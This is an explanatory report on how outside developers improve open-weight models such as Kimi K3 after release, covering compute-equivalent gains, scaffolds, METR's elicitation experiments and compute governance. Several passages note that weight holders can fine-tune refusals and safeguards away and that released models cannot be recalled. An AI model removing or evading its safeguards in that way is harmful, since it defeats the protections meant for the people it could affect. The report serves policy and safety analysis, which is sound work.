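# How outside developers improve open-weight AI models after release, and how far this raises public capability

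## What others can do with published weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, usually under a licence. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) credits Meta with popularising open-weight large language models when it released Llama in 2023; the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to them with its R1 model in early 2025. OpenAI and Google now also offer open-weight model families, but provide their most capable systems only through services they control.

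Outside developers can keep working on a model after its weights are published. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on far less data than its initial training used. They also compress it, merge it with other models, and write software that lets it search the web or run code. Any such technique that improves what a model can do after its initial training is called a post-training enhancement. Whether a published model keeps getting more useful depends on how much these enhancements add, how much they cost, and who can use the results.

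Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a recent and very large open-weight model. Moonshot announced it in mid-July 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the launch post, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026). The open-weight models that *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares have between 375 billion and 975 billion. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), more than many laptops can store.

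### From pretraining to a finished model

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside a model. To produce text, a program breaks the input into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns them into numbers, multiplies those by the weights through many layers, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. Most of what a model has learned is therefore stored in the weights file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer for anything. Krywko points out that customers of GPT or Claude, by contrast, use the model without having a copy of it.

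Developers train models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Moonshot pretrained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). A pretrained model continues documents fluently but follows instructions unreliably, which post-training is meant to fix. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes three steps in K3's post-training. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, many of them long tasks that involved tools. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the trainer updates it towards the attempts that score well. Moonshot ran this separately for three kinds of task at three levels of reasoning effort, which produced nine specialised models. Finally, it used distillation, in which one model learns from another, to train a single model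 to match all nine.

Post-training keeps updating the weights that pretraining set, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An outsider can load the published weights and continue training from where the developer stopped. Moonshot AI's collection page, *Kimi-K2* (2025), offers a pretrained version of K2 and several post-trained ones, so outsiders can choose which to start from. Whichever released model they start from is called the base model, and the result of fine-tuning, compressing or merging it is called a derivative.

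According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that capability gains increasingly come from post-training. Outside developers can do post-training on published weights themselves, but they have less left to improve if the original developer has already done a great deal of it.

### Training compute and inference compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the computation that each use of the trained model takes. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. "Active" matters because K2 and K3 are mixtures of experts: they hold many alternative blocks of parameters and use only a few of them for any one token. K2 activates 32 billion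 of its 1 trillion parameters, and K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. For K2's pretraining the rule gives

$$6 \times (3.2\times10^{10}) \times (1.55\times10^{13}) \approx 3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Running K2 takes only the two operations for the prediction, so a 10,000-token answer takes about $6\times10^{14}$ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about $2\times10^{20}$, roughly one part in 15,000 of the pretraining. These figures are rough, and reinforcement learning in particular can take far more compute than the size of its final dataset suggests, because the model has to generate every attempt before it can be scored. Neurohive reports that Moonshot created some 51 million sandboxes (isolated test environments) in training and evaluating K3. Still, fine-tuning takes so much less compute than pretraining that a modest laboratory can alter a model it could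 never have trained, provided its machines are large enough to hold the model.

Using more compute at inference can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. K3 has low, high and maximum settings for how long it reasons before answering, and whoever runs it must supply the extra compute for a longer setting on every task. Researchers have compared such gains with the effect of more training using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a benchmark score by the same amount.

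### What outsiders can change

A holder of the weights can alter everything in the table below. A paying user of a closed model can alter some of it.

| What changes | Holder of open weights | Paying user of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Can fine-tune on any data, merge with compatible models and keep the result | Only where the provider sells fine-tuning; the provider keeps the weights |
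| Precision (bits per parameter) | Can choose, usually trading some accuracy for memory | No |
| Scaffold (the program that gives a model memory and a loop of actions) | Yes | Yes |
| Tools | Yes | Yes, within the provider's filters |

Customers can have some control over a model's parameters without downloading them. The K3 licence, on Moonshot AI's download page *Kimi-K3*, defines a hosting business as one whose customers get "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data", and it counts fine-tuning through an API (a connection over which one program calls another) as part of that business. Customers of such a service can change how a model behaves, but they cannot take the changed model elsewhere.

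Anyone who wants a smaller K3 starts from a model that Moonshot has already compressed. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained it to run with most of its weights at 4 bits, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The published files are somewhat larger, partly because the attention layers, the vision encoder and a few other components stay at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

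Access to weights makes the least difference with scaffolds, since closed models can also run in scaffolds that their developers did not write, as some do in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. According to the card, K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, in Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3 in an independent one, mini-SWE-agent. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, it scored 72.9 in the company's scaffold and 73.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. These differences of under a point suggest that the choice between these scaffolds hardly mattered for K3, though they don't show how it would perform with a poor scaffold or none.

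Holders of weights can often train refusals away, however, whereas paying users of a closed model can do little about the provider's filters. On the 80 tasks of the in-house benchmark, which include some on cybersecurity and safety, Claude Fable 5 returned 13 fallbacks (the service substitutes a downgraded response) and one refusal, and a cyber guard on GPT-5.6 Sol caused ten refusals. Users of closed models also don't control which version is running. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares a hosted model with an open-weight Korean one and notes that a user can pin open weights and rerun them indefinitely, while a hosted model can drift between studies.

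### The public capability floor

The public capability floor is the best performance that anyone with a given budget can reach using openly available models and methods. For a particular task it can be written as

$$F(b) = \max\{\, s(m,e) : c(m,e) \le b \,\},$$

where $m$ is any published model, $e$ any published combination of enhancements, $s$ the score they reach together, $c$ the full cost of getting there (hardware, data and labour included) and $b$ the budget. The definition makes the floor a curve, with a different height for a hobbyist and for a government. It also builds in a ratchet. A new publication adds an option to the set, and an extra option can't lower a maximum. The floor at a given budget falls only if something gets dearer, for instance because a cheap host shuts down.

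The definition excludes closed models, even though in July 2026 anyone with a credit card and an eligible account could rent one that scored higher than K3. Their developers can refuse a request, watch for misuse or end an account, so access to them is conditional, unlike access to a downloaded file. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the research institute's work on the subject, gives one point on the curve. In October 2026 its researchers reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.

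The floor can rise because the best score goes up, because the same score becomes cheaper, or because more people can reach it. K3 changed these three by very different amounts. It raised the best open-weight score. According to codepointer, K3 scored 57.1 at release on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 51.1 for the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and 59.9 for the leading closed model.

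Cost is harder to judge. DeepSeek's R1 had become known for running cheaply, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that K3 was not a cheap substitute, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Price per token can mislead, since models differ in how many tokens they use. According to Moonshot's figures, reported by Neurohive, K3 cost $2.03 per task on a web-browsing benchmark, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. But no open-weight model had reached K3's overall score before, so there was no earlier public price for K3 to undercut. Costs tend to fall later, with smaller models and compressed derivatives. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

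Releasing K3's weights was enough by itself to widen access within days. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Krywko reports. Once the weights were out, Willison counted seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Supply no longer depended on one company's machines. Running K3 privately still takes more hardware than any household has. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that AI models run on) for efficiency, though a smaller installation may work.

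A single index also hides how much public capability varies between tasks. K3 came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that an independent British test found its cyber capabilities far behind theirs. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its general index in May 2026, and by six to seven months on its cyber index in October.

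These lags measure how quickly new open-weight models appear, not how much outsiders improve old ones. The six-point gap between GLM-5.2 and K3 came from Moonshot's own training. Outsiders raise the floor only to the extent that the public can get more from the same base model later than it could at release.

### Published and private enhancements

An enhancement raises public capability only if other people can use it. The K3 licence lets anyone modify and fine-tune the model without having to publish the result. Suppose a company fine-tunes K3 on its own records and gets a much better model for insurance claims. If it keeps the weights private, only the company and the customers it continues to sell to will benefit. If it publishes the new weights, anyone who can run K3 gets the whole gain at once. If it publishes only the method, the gain reaches those with the data, skill and money to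 repeat the work.

Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and parts of its training infrastructure, but Neurohive notes that it kept the training datasets. Others can therefore build on K3 but can't reproduce it from scratch. Outsiders can test public derivatives of open-weight models, but they know private ones mostly through their owners' claims. Benchmarks of public models therefore understate what the best-equipped users of open weights can do. A company's announcement of a gain also doesn't prove that the public has access to it.

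### Recall and compute governance

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from every user by shutting down its servers. If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, the easiest source would be gone, but the hosts and anyone else who has downloaded the files would still have complete working copies. Moonshot has no list of those copies and no technical way to reach them. Better safeguards in a later version don't change the earlier one, which people can keep using. The Centre for Future Generations' policy report *Beyond the binary* concludes that nobody can contain such models after release, and that users can fine-tune them to get around built-in safeguards.

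This matters to compute governance, which tries to manage AI through computing power, for example by export controls on chips or by duties that begin when a training run passes a set number of operations. These measures affect the training of large models but have little effect on what people do to one that is already public. A rule that began at $10^{24}$ FLOP would cover K2's pretraining, on the estimate above, but not the billion-token fine-tune, which falls below that threshold by a factor of about five thousand even though the fine-tuned model builds on all of that pretraining. If a regulator discovers a dangerous enhancement a year later, the developer cannot take the base model back. Publication can also weaken controls on chips. American export rules have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced hardware since 2022, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that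 releasing the weights lets a company like Moonshot draw on computing capacity that others have built. Chip controls still affect who can serve a model of K3's size to many users, because that takes a great deal of inference compute, but their effect weakens as derivatives get small enough for ordinary machines.

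## The 2023 survey that converted enhancements into training compute

Post-training enhancements are hard to compare because each improves something different, and testers report results in their benchmark's own unit. A ten-point gain on competition maths problems may be a bigger or smaller advance than a ten-point gain on a multiple-choice knowledge test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute as a common unit and used it to define a measure called the compute-equivalent gain.

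The survey estimated gains from published results, mostly from the papers that introduced each technique, and included no new experiments. It sorted the techniques into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolds, solution choice (producing many candidate answers and picking one) and data for fine-tuning. Most of the gains it could estimate were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and many by more than 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. If those numbers held for current open-weight models, a group with a hundredth of a developer's compute could improve a model as much as the developer could by training with five or twenty times the compute.

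### How the gain is calculated

Larger training runs raise scores on many different tasks in a fairly regular way, which makes training compute a reasonable yardstick for how capable a model is. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model whose training used compute $C$ and measure its score, $p$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of such a model with the enhancement, $p^*$.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need in order to score $p^*$.
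4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

If an enhanced model scores as well as a plain model trained with five times its compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues add that the training runs should be compute-optimal, meaning that the developer split the compute between model size and training text in the way that gives the best score. If the plain model's training wasted compute, the calculated gain is too large.

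The estimates get rough in step 3. Developers train models in only a few sizes, so there is almost never a plain model that scores exactly $p^*$. More often, a small enhanced model beats a plain model 10 or 20 times its size. The plain model would need still more compute to catch up, so the ratio between the two is only a lower bound, and most of the survey's figures therefore have a "greater than" sign.

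Where no such pair existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes fitted a line. They assumed that a plain model's score rises by a fixed number of points, $m$, each time its training compute grows tenfold, which gives

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{(p^*-p)/m}.$$

One maths technique added 8 points to the baseline score. That score had risen by 20 points with 200 times more training compute, so the technique was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

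### Toolformer as a worked example

Timo Schick and colleagues made Toolformer in early 2023 from GPT-J, an open-weight model that other developers had published in 2021. They fine-tuned it to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, on benchmarks for factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates.

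GPT-J's original training took about $1.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, which comes to about 260 million tokens. Counting 6 billion parameters and six operations per parameter per token, Davidson and colleagues got

$$6 \times (6\times10^{9}) \times (2.6\times10^{8}) \approx 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP},$$

a little under 0.1% of the original training. GPT-3 took about $3.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Dividing that by GPT-J's $1.5\times10^{22}$ gives roughly 21, so the gain on those benchmarks is above 20. It is smaller than the ratio of the two models' parameters, about 26, because GPT-J had trained on more text than GPT-3.

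On question answering, Toolformer beat OPT-66B, which took about $1.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train, so the gain is above 7. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even though it could call a translator, so the gain is 1. The gain from this one enhancement therefore ranges from 1 to over 20, depending on the task.

The lower bound of 20 is also uncertain. GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different developers and differ in training data as well as size, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 was also far from compute-optimal. It trained on 300 billion tokens, while a rule of thumb used elsewhere in the paper (tokens equal to about twice the square root of the training FLOP) gives about 1.1 trillion. Better use of the same compute would have produced a stronger plain model, which Toolformer might not have beaten.

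Still, the case is directly relevant to whether published models keep improving. GPT-J's weights had been public for well over a year when Schick and colleagues gave it abilities that nobody could have got from it at release, using less than a thousandth of its training compute.

### Gains and costs across the five categories

The table gives six of the survey's entries. The one-time cost is the fine-tuning compute as a share of the original training compute. The inference cost is the compute needed to answer, as a multiple of what the plain model uses.

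| Enhancement | Category | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 on three kinds of question, 1 on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS agent | Scaffold | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Verification | Solution choice | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
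| Data cleaning | Data | Over 67 on maths, about 5 on other science benchmarks | About 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Data | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | 1 |

Chain of thought means prompting a model to reason step by step before it answers, usually by showing it a few worked examples. It needs no training, but it makes the model's output up to ten times longer. On a benchmark of school maths problems, it improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion version did, so the gain is equivalent to about 9 times the training compute.

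LATS is a scaffold that explores possible solutions as a branching tree. At each level, the model proposes several candidates, the program tests them, and the model reflects on what went wrong before trying again. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 without it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold, based on common guesses at the two models' training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

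Both the inference compute and the performance comparison behind this estimate proved unreliable. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, recounted the model calls and found that LATS used about 168 times the compute of plain inference, not 80 times, which the LATS developers confirmed. They also collected four published scores for plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, so whether it beat GPT-4 depends on which GPT-4 score one uses.

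Verification uses a second copy of the model. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, had the original model write 100 solutions to each problem, and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. This way, a 6-billion-parameter model outperformed a 175-billion-parameter one that had only been fine-tuned on the same problems. A later version trained the verifier on human judgements of every step in a solution, using around 0.001% as much compute as the original training. But it needed 800,000 labels, which would take over 1,100 hours to produce even at five seconds each. Davidson and colleagues counted only compute, so their figures leave out this labour.

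Data cleaning used the most compute of any enhancement in the survey. Google's researchers noticed that standard methods for preparing web text strip out mathematical notation, so they prepared a collection of scientific papers that kept it and fine-tuned PaLM on them to make a model called Minerva. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the two hardest benchmarks, but even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below that PaLM on the two easier ones. The fine-tuning used about a tenth as much compute as training PaLM, which was still more than most outside developers could obtain.

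InstructGPT is GPT-3 after the kind of post-training that is now standard. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 human demonstrations of following an instruction, trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to push GPT-3 towards answers that the second model rated highly. People preferred the resulting answers so strongly that the survey estimates the gain as equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute. This is the least reliable number in the table. OpenAI had optimised the model for the same preference that the raters measured. The figure also multiplies two estimates, over 30 for the demonstrations and over 130 for the reinforcement learning. Checking it would take a plain GPT-3 with some 5 trillion parameters, which nobody trained.

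In most of these cases, the companies that owned GPT-3 and PaLM enhanced their own models using weights the public never had, so they don't show outsiders improving somebody else's release. Three of the survey's examples began from weights that others had released. Two were Toolformer and Orca, a 13-billion-parameter derivative of Meta's LLaMA that learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests (a gain of about 10, at 2.5% of the training compute). In the third, GPT-Neo models practised on programming puzzles that language models had written.

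The enhancements also differ in who supplies the compute. The maker of a fine-tuned derivative uses extra compute once and its users need no more than before, while LATS and verification require extra compute from users on every task. If a 10,000-token answer from Kimi K2 takes about $6\times10^{14}$ FLOP, running it through LATS would take about $10^{17}$. That is small for a single task, at one part in 30 million of K2's pretraining compute, but the total would be large for a company with millions of customers.

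### Where the gains were small or absent

Several techniques in the survey helped on one kind of task and hardly anywhere else. DeepMind's researchers let a finished model look up similar passages in a large database while it predicted text. This gave a gain of 43 on Wikipedia text but made almost no difference on two other collections. Lifland and colleagues attribute the high figure to the database containing text very close to the test material. Showing a model a few solved examples gave a gain above 26 on one group of language tests and about 2 on two others.

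Some parts of a successful package of enhancements may contribute nothing. DeepMind added six techniques, one at a time, to AlphaCode, a model for programming contests. With 1,000 candidate solutions per problem, the solve rate went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three of the six additions lowered the score, two of them only slightly. Even so, the full package let a version with under a third of the parameters beat the plain model, a gain equivalent to about 6 times the training compute.

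A high gain in the table is therefore a poor guide to how much an enhancement will help with an outside developer's own task. Extra training compute helps a model broadly, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute. A calculator, for example, only improves arithmetic. Chain of thought, agent scaffolds and taking the most common of many answers help more broadly than a calculator, but less broadly than extra training compute.

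### How far the numbers hold up

The survey relies on published papers, so its estimates depend on which tests and comparisons researchers chose to make. Researchers tend to test a technique where it works, and are more likely to compare it with a much larger model if the comparison makes the technique look good. Davidson and colleagues then kept the highest gain from all the model pairs they could form on a benchmark. This is a sensible way to tighten a lower bound, but it favours the pair with the weakest large model. They say they have little confidence in any individual estimate and more in the overall picture.

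The gain also depends heavily on the baseline. The fitted formula has $m$ in the denominator of an exponent, so where extra compute hardly helps, even a modest improvement becomes a huge multiple. In the maths example above, an 8-point improvement equalled a gain of 8 because 200 times the compute had added 20 points. If it had added 10, the same improvement would have equalled a gain of almost 70. For Minerva, the formula gave a gain of 1,700 on one maths benchmark, and 1.2 million once the model also took a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high. The values mostly reflect how little PaLM had improved at maths with scale.

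Chain of thought provides the clearest test, because Davidson and colleagues estimated it twice. With PaLM, they found it was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 9 or more. But PaLM's largest version had trained on too little text for its size, which made the step up to it look less useful than it should have. With newer models from Anthropic, which were probably better trained, the multiplier was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Part of the drop comes from the tasks, which involved less maths. On the eighth benchmark, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, yet the formula gave a multiplier of 0.05, equivalent to losing most of the training compute. This happened because the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one, so the line used to convert scores into compute sloped the wrong way.

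Some improvements have no compute-equivalent. A language model without tools can't operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft, however much compute went into its training, so Davidson and colleagues left out figures for several agents. The omission matters for open-weight models because a scaffold that lets a model act for the first time may change what the public can do more than any improvement in the table.

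Baselines with little post-training also make the enhancements look larger. The GPT-Neo puzzle experiment's gain of more than 22 was measured against a model that had no coding practice. In a related experiment, practice on puzzle solutions raised a small model's score from 7.5% to 38.2% when a program had checked the solutions, and to 21.5% when they were unchecked. For a developer who had already trained on unchecked solutions, checking them would add about 17 points, not 31. Outsiders had a lot of room to improve the models of 2022. They have much less with Kimi K3, which Moonshot has already post-trained, so the gains reported in 2023 probably overstate what outsiders would get from it.

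The gain also changes with scale. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, while Lifland and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the idea to pretraining methods, therefore treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. Newer evidence suggests that the base model matters too. In controlled experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that more pretraining data made scores rise faster per unit of reinforcement learning compute. If that holds for large models, the same reinforcement learning will improve a strong base model more than a weak one, and no fixed multiplier can describe the gain.

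Multiplying the gains together does not give the techniques' combined effect. The survey's largest figures come from combinations, so some techniques do add to each other. But Davidson and colleagues found few papers that reported techniques both separately and together, and they suspected diminishing returns. For example, a model that already checks its arithmetic with a calculator gains less from a verifier that catches arithmetic mistakes.

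### The attempt to forecast a trend

Lifland and colleagues, working with SaferAI, a group that assesses the risks of advanced models, wanted to know how much more capable a published or stolen model becomes as others develop enhancements for it over the following years. This is the most important question for open weights. Answering it requires a rate of improvement over time, but the survey gave only a list of techniques.

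They first lowered the survey's figures to their guesses of what each technique would be worth on an average task. InstructGPT's figure fell from thousands to 30, and chain of thought's fell to 3. The figure for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to use a web browser, fell to 8 because browsing mainly helps with questions of fact. They then estimated how well the techniques within each category combine. By late 2023 this gave totals of 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools.

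To combine the categories, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest, $G_0$ to $G_4$, and gave each one less weight than the one before:

$$G = G_0 \times G_1^{0.6} \times G_2^{0.36} \times G_3^{0.216} \times G_4^{0.13}.$$

The formula's exponents are powers of a constant, 0.6, which is a guess. With these totals, the formula gives about 45,000. A constant of 0.3 would give about 1,200 and 0.8 about 2.4 million, while multiplying the totals directly would give about 860 million. With 0.6, the trend fitted over time is a tenfold increase each year. Lifland and colleagues report that constants from 0.3 to 0.8, all of which they consider defensible, give a fourfold to fortyfold increase each year, and they ask readers not to take the number too seriously.

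The researchers' main conclusion was that the data are insufficient to show how enhancements combine, and that only experiments would settle the question. The literature had almost nothing on it, and the little they found surprised them. They had expected LATS to make an earlier scaffold, ReAct, redundant. On a question-answering benchmark, the two together gave a gain of about 1,850, slightly more than the 1,600 that multiplying the separate gains would predict. This is a single result from one benchmark, and it depends on a line fitted through two scores.

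A second problem is that the base model changes from one technique to the next. Newer techniques were applied to newer, usually larger models and used more compute of their own. Lifland and colleagues had limited themselves to enhancements that use at most 100 times the compute of plain inference, but the total includes verification and LATS, which both exceed that limit. A rising trend in the literature could therefore come from larger base models or greater compute use as well as from better methods.

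Holding the base model fixed would probably also reveal a limit on the gain. Lifland and colleagues say that practically no enhancement could bring GPT-2, from 2019, up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming, so the gain for that model on that task must stop below a factor of 10,000. A gain that grew tenfold each year would pass that limit within four years. The published results can't show how soon a real model reaches its limit.

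The survey proposed taking one base model, running every workable combination of enhancements on it across a set of benchmarks, and reporting the scores directly. Much of the code needed for this is freely available. The survey also advised against using the compute-equivalent gain over long periods, since a very large value may only mean that scaling has stopped helping on the task.

### Later estimates

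Nobody appears to have repeated the survey on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to an update is Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), which estimated the gain from using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length, a technique that did not exist in its modern form in 2023. The paper fitted a curve of benchmark scores against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning counterpart. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Across three maths and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of 10.

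This method improves on the survey's lower bounds by using a full curve, but the model pairs are partly guesswork because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said which model each reasoning version started from. For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch's researchers attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to longer reasoning at inference, which made outputs 10 to 20 times longer. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement.

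They could not produce an estimate for any open-weight family. They had too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen and DeepSeek. In addition, DeepSeek's V3 model had learned in part from an early version of R1, the reasoning model later built from V3, so a before-and-after comparison would start from a base that already contained some of the enhancement.

Some later publications repeat the old numbers without all their caveats. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised the survey as 16 methods that generally need under 1% of pretraining compute and give about a fivefold gain, but did not mention how much the gain varies by task. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a policy analysis, repeats Epoch's tenfold figure and names the three benchmarks but omits the range from 1 to 100. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more careful.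 It uses the survey in an estimate of how fast AI progresses, and notes that nearly all the techniques date from 2022 and 2023, which leaves little history to extrapolate from.

Research on newer systems has mostly used other measures. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds on recent models by price and accuracy. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the advice to report scores directly. It used about 7,000 performance results to estimate the highest benchmark scores that models reach at each level of pretraining compute with current post-training methods. Such a curve could show a developer what score to expect from a given compute budget. But it compares different models, so it could rise from one year to the next because new releases are better, even if no old model has improved.

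## Scaffolds and tools: two measurements that seem to disagree

Far more people can improve a scaffold than can fine-tune a large model, but researchers' estimates of how much a better scaffold adds differ widely. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, found in 2024 and again in 2026 that elaborate scaffolds did little or no better than plain ones. Gundlach and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard in 2026 and found that scaffolds explained more of the differences in performance than models did. Most of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things and started from different baselines.

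### How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

A language model only produces text. It can write a command that would list the files in a folder, but nothing happens until another program runs the command. The scaffold is that program, and it works in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, some instructions, and a list of tools with the format for using each one.
2. The model writes a reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a search query or a line of code in the agreed format, the scaffold picks it out and runs it.
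3. The scaffold adds the result (search hits, program output or an error message) to the text so far.
4. Long jobs can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once, so many scaffolds also summarise or drop older material, or save notes to a file that the model can reopen.
5. The scaffold sends the updated text back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

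The weights stay the same throughout. The agent's memory of the job is simply the text that the scaffold has kept.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, use a short task to show how much the details of a scaffold matter. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one article. One question depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. Their scaffold searches exactly twice. The model summarises the passages from the first search and writes a follow-up query, then answers from the summaries of both searches. In the original version, the follow-up query only restated the question, so the second search missed the article about the producer, George Litto, in all 128 attempts. The model reported that the passages did not mention the producer. A revised scaffold searched for the connecting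 name found in the first round. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

The loop also explains why scaffolds can differ so much in price. Each step sends the model all the text so far. If every step adds $a$ tokens, then over $n$ steps the model reads

$$a(1+2+\dots+n) = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, a 50-step job produces 50,000 tokens of text, but the model reads about 1.3 million. Providers often charge less for text that they have already processed, which softens the effect. Even so, a scaffold that needs half as many steps, or that trims its text as it goes, can do the same job for a fraction of the cost.

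### METR's experiments

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much more capable a model might become after its safety evaluation, through further work by its developer or by outsiders who got hold of the weights. It ran a series of agents on 195 fairly easy tasks it had assembled in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, server repairs, science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, by which point the scores had levelled off.

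The first agent, the pretrained version of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold with only a command line and Python, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. GPT-4 as released in June 2023, after OpenAI's own post-training, reached 30% in the same scaffold. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls, then added tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. Finally, it added a reward model, a second copy of GPT-4 trained on 8,947 human ratings to judge possible actions. At every step, the agent proposed eight actions and the scaffold carried out the one the reward model rated highest, which roughly doubled the tokens used for the same number of steps. The success rate rose to 38%, but both scores had a margin of error of six points either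 way, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a scaffold can easily lower a model's score.

METR gave several reasons why the eight points could be too low. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, which offered only training on example outputs and probably adjusted only a small set of parameters. Full access to the weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has, might have given substantially better results. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. It could not test scaffolds like LATS, for which the 2023 survey had estimated a compute-equivalent gain above 10, because LATS relies on feedback after each of several submissions and METR's tasks allowed only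 one. The eight points could also be too high, because METR chose tasks partly for how well they separated its agents and spent only a day or two on prompting the pretrained model.

OpenAI's post-training added 25 points and METR's work added only 8, which fits the expectation that outsiders have less to add once a developer has post-trained its model.

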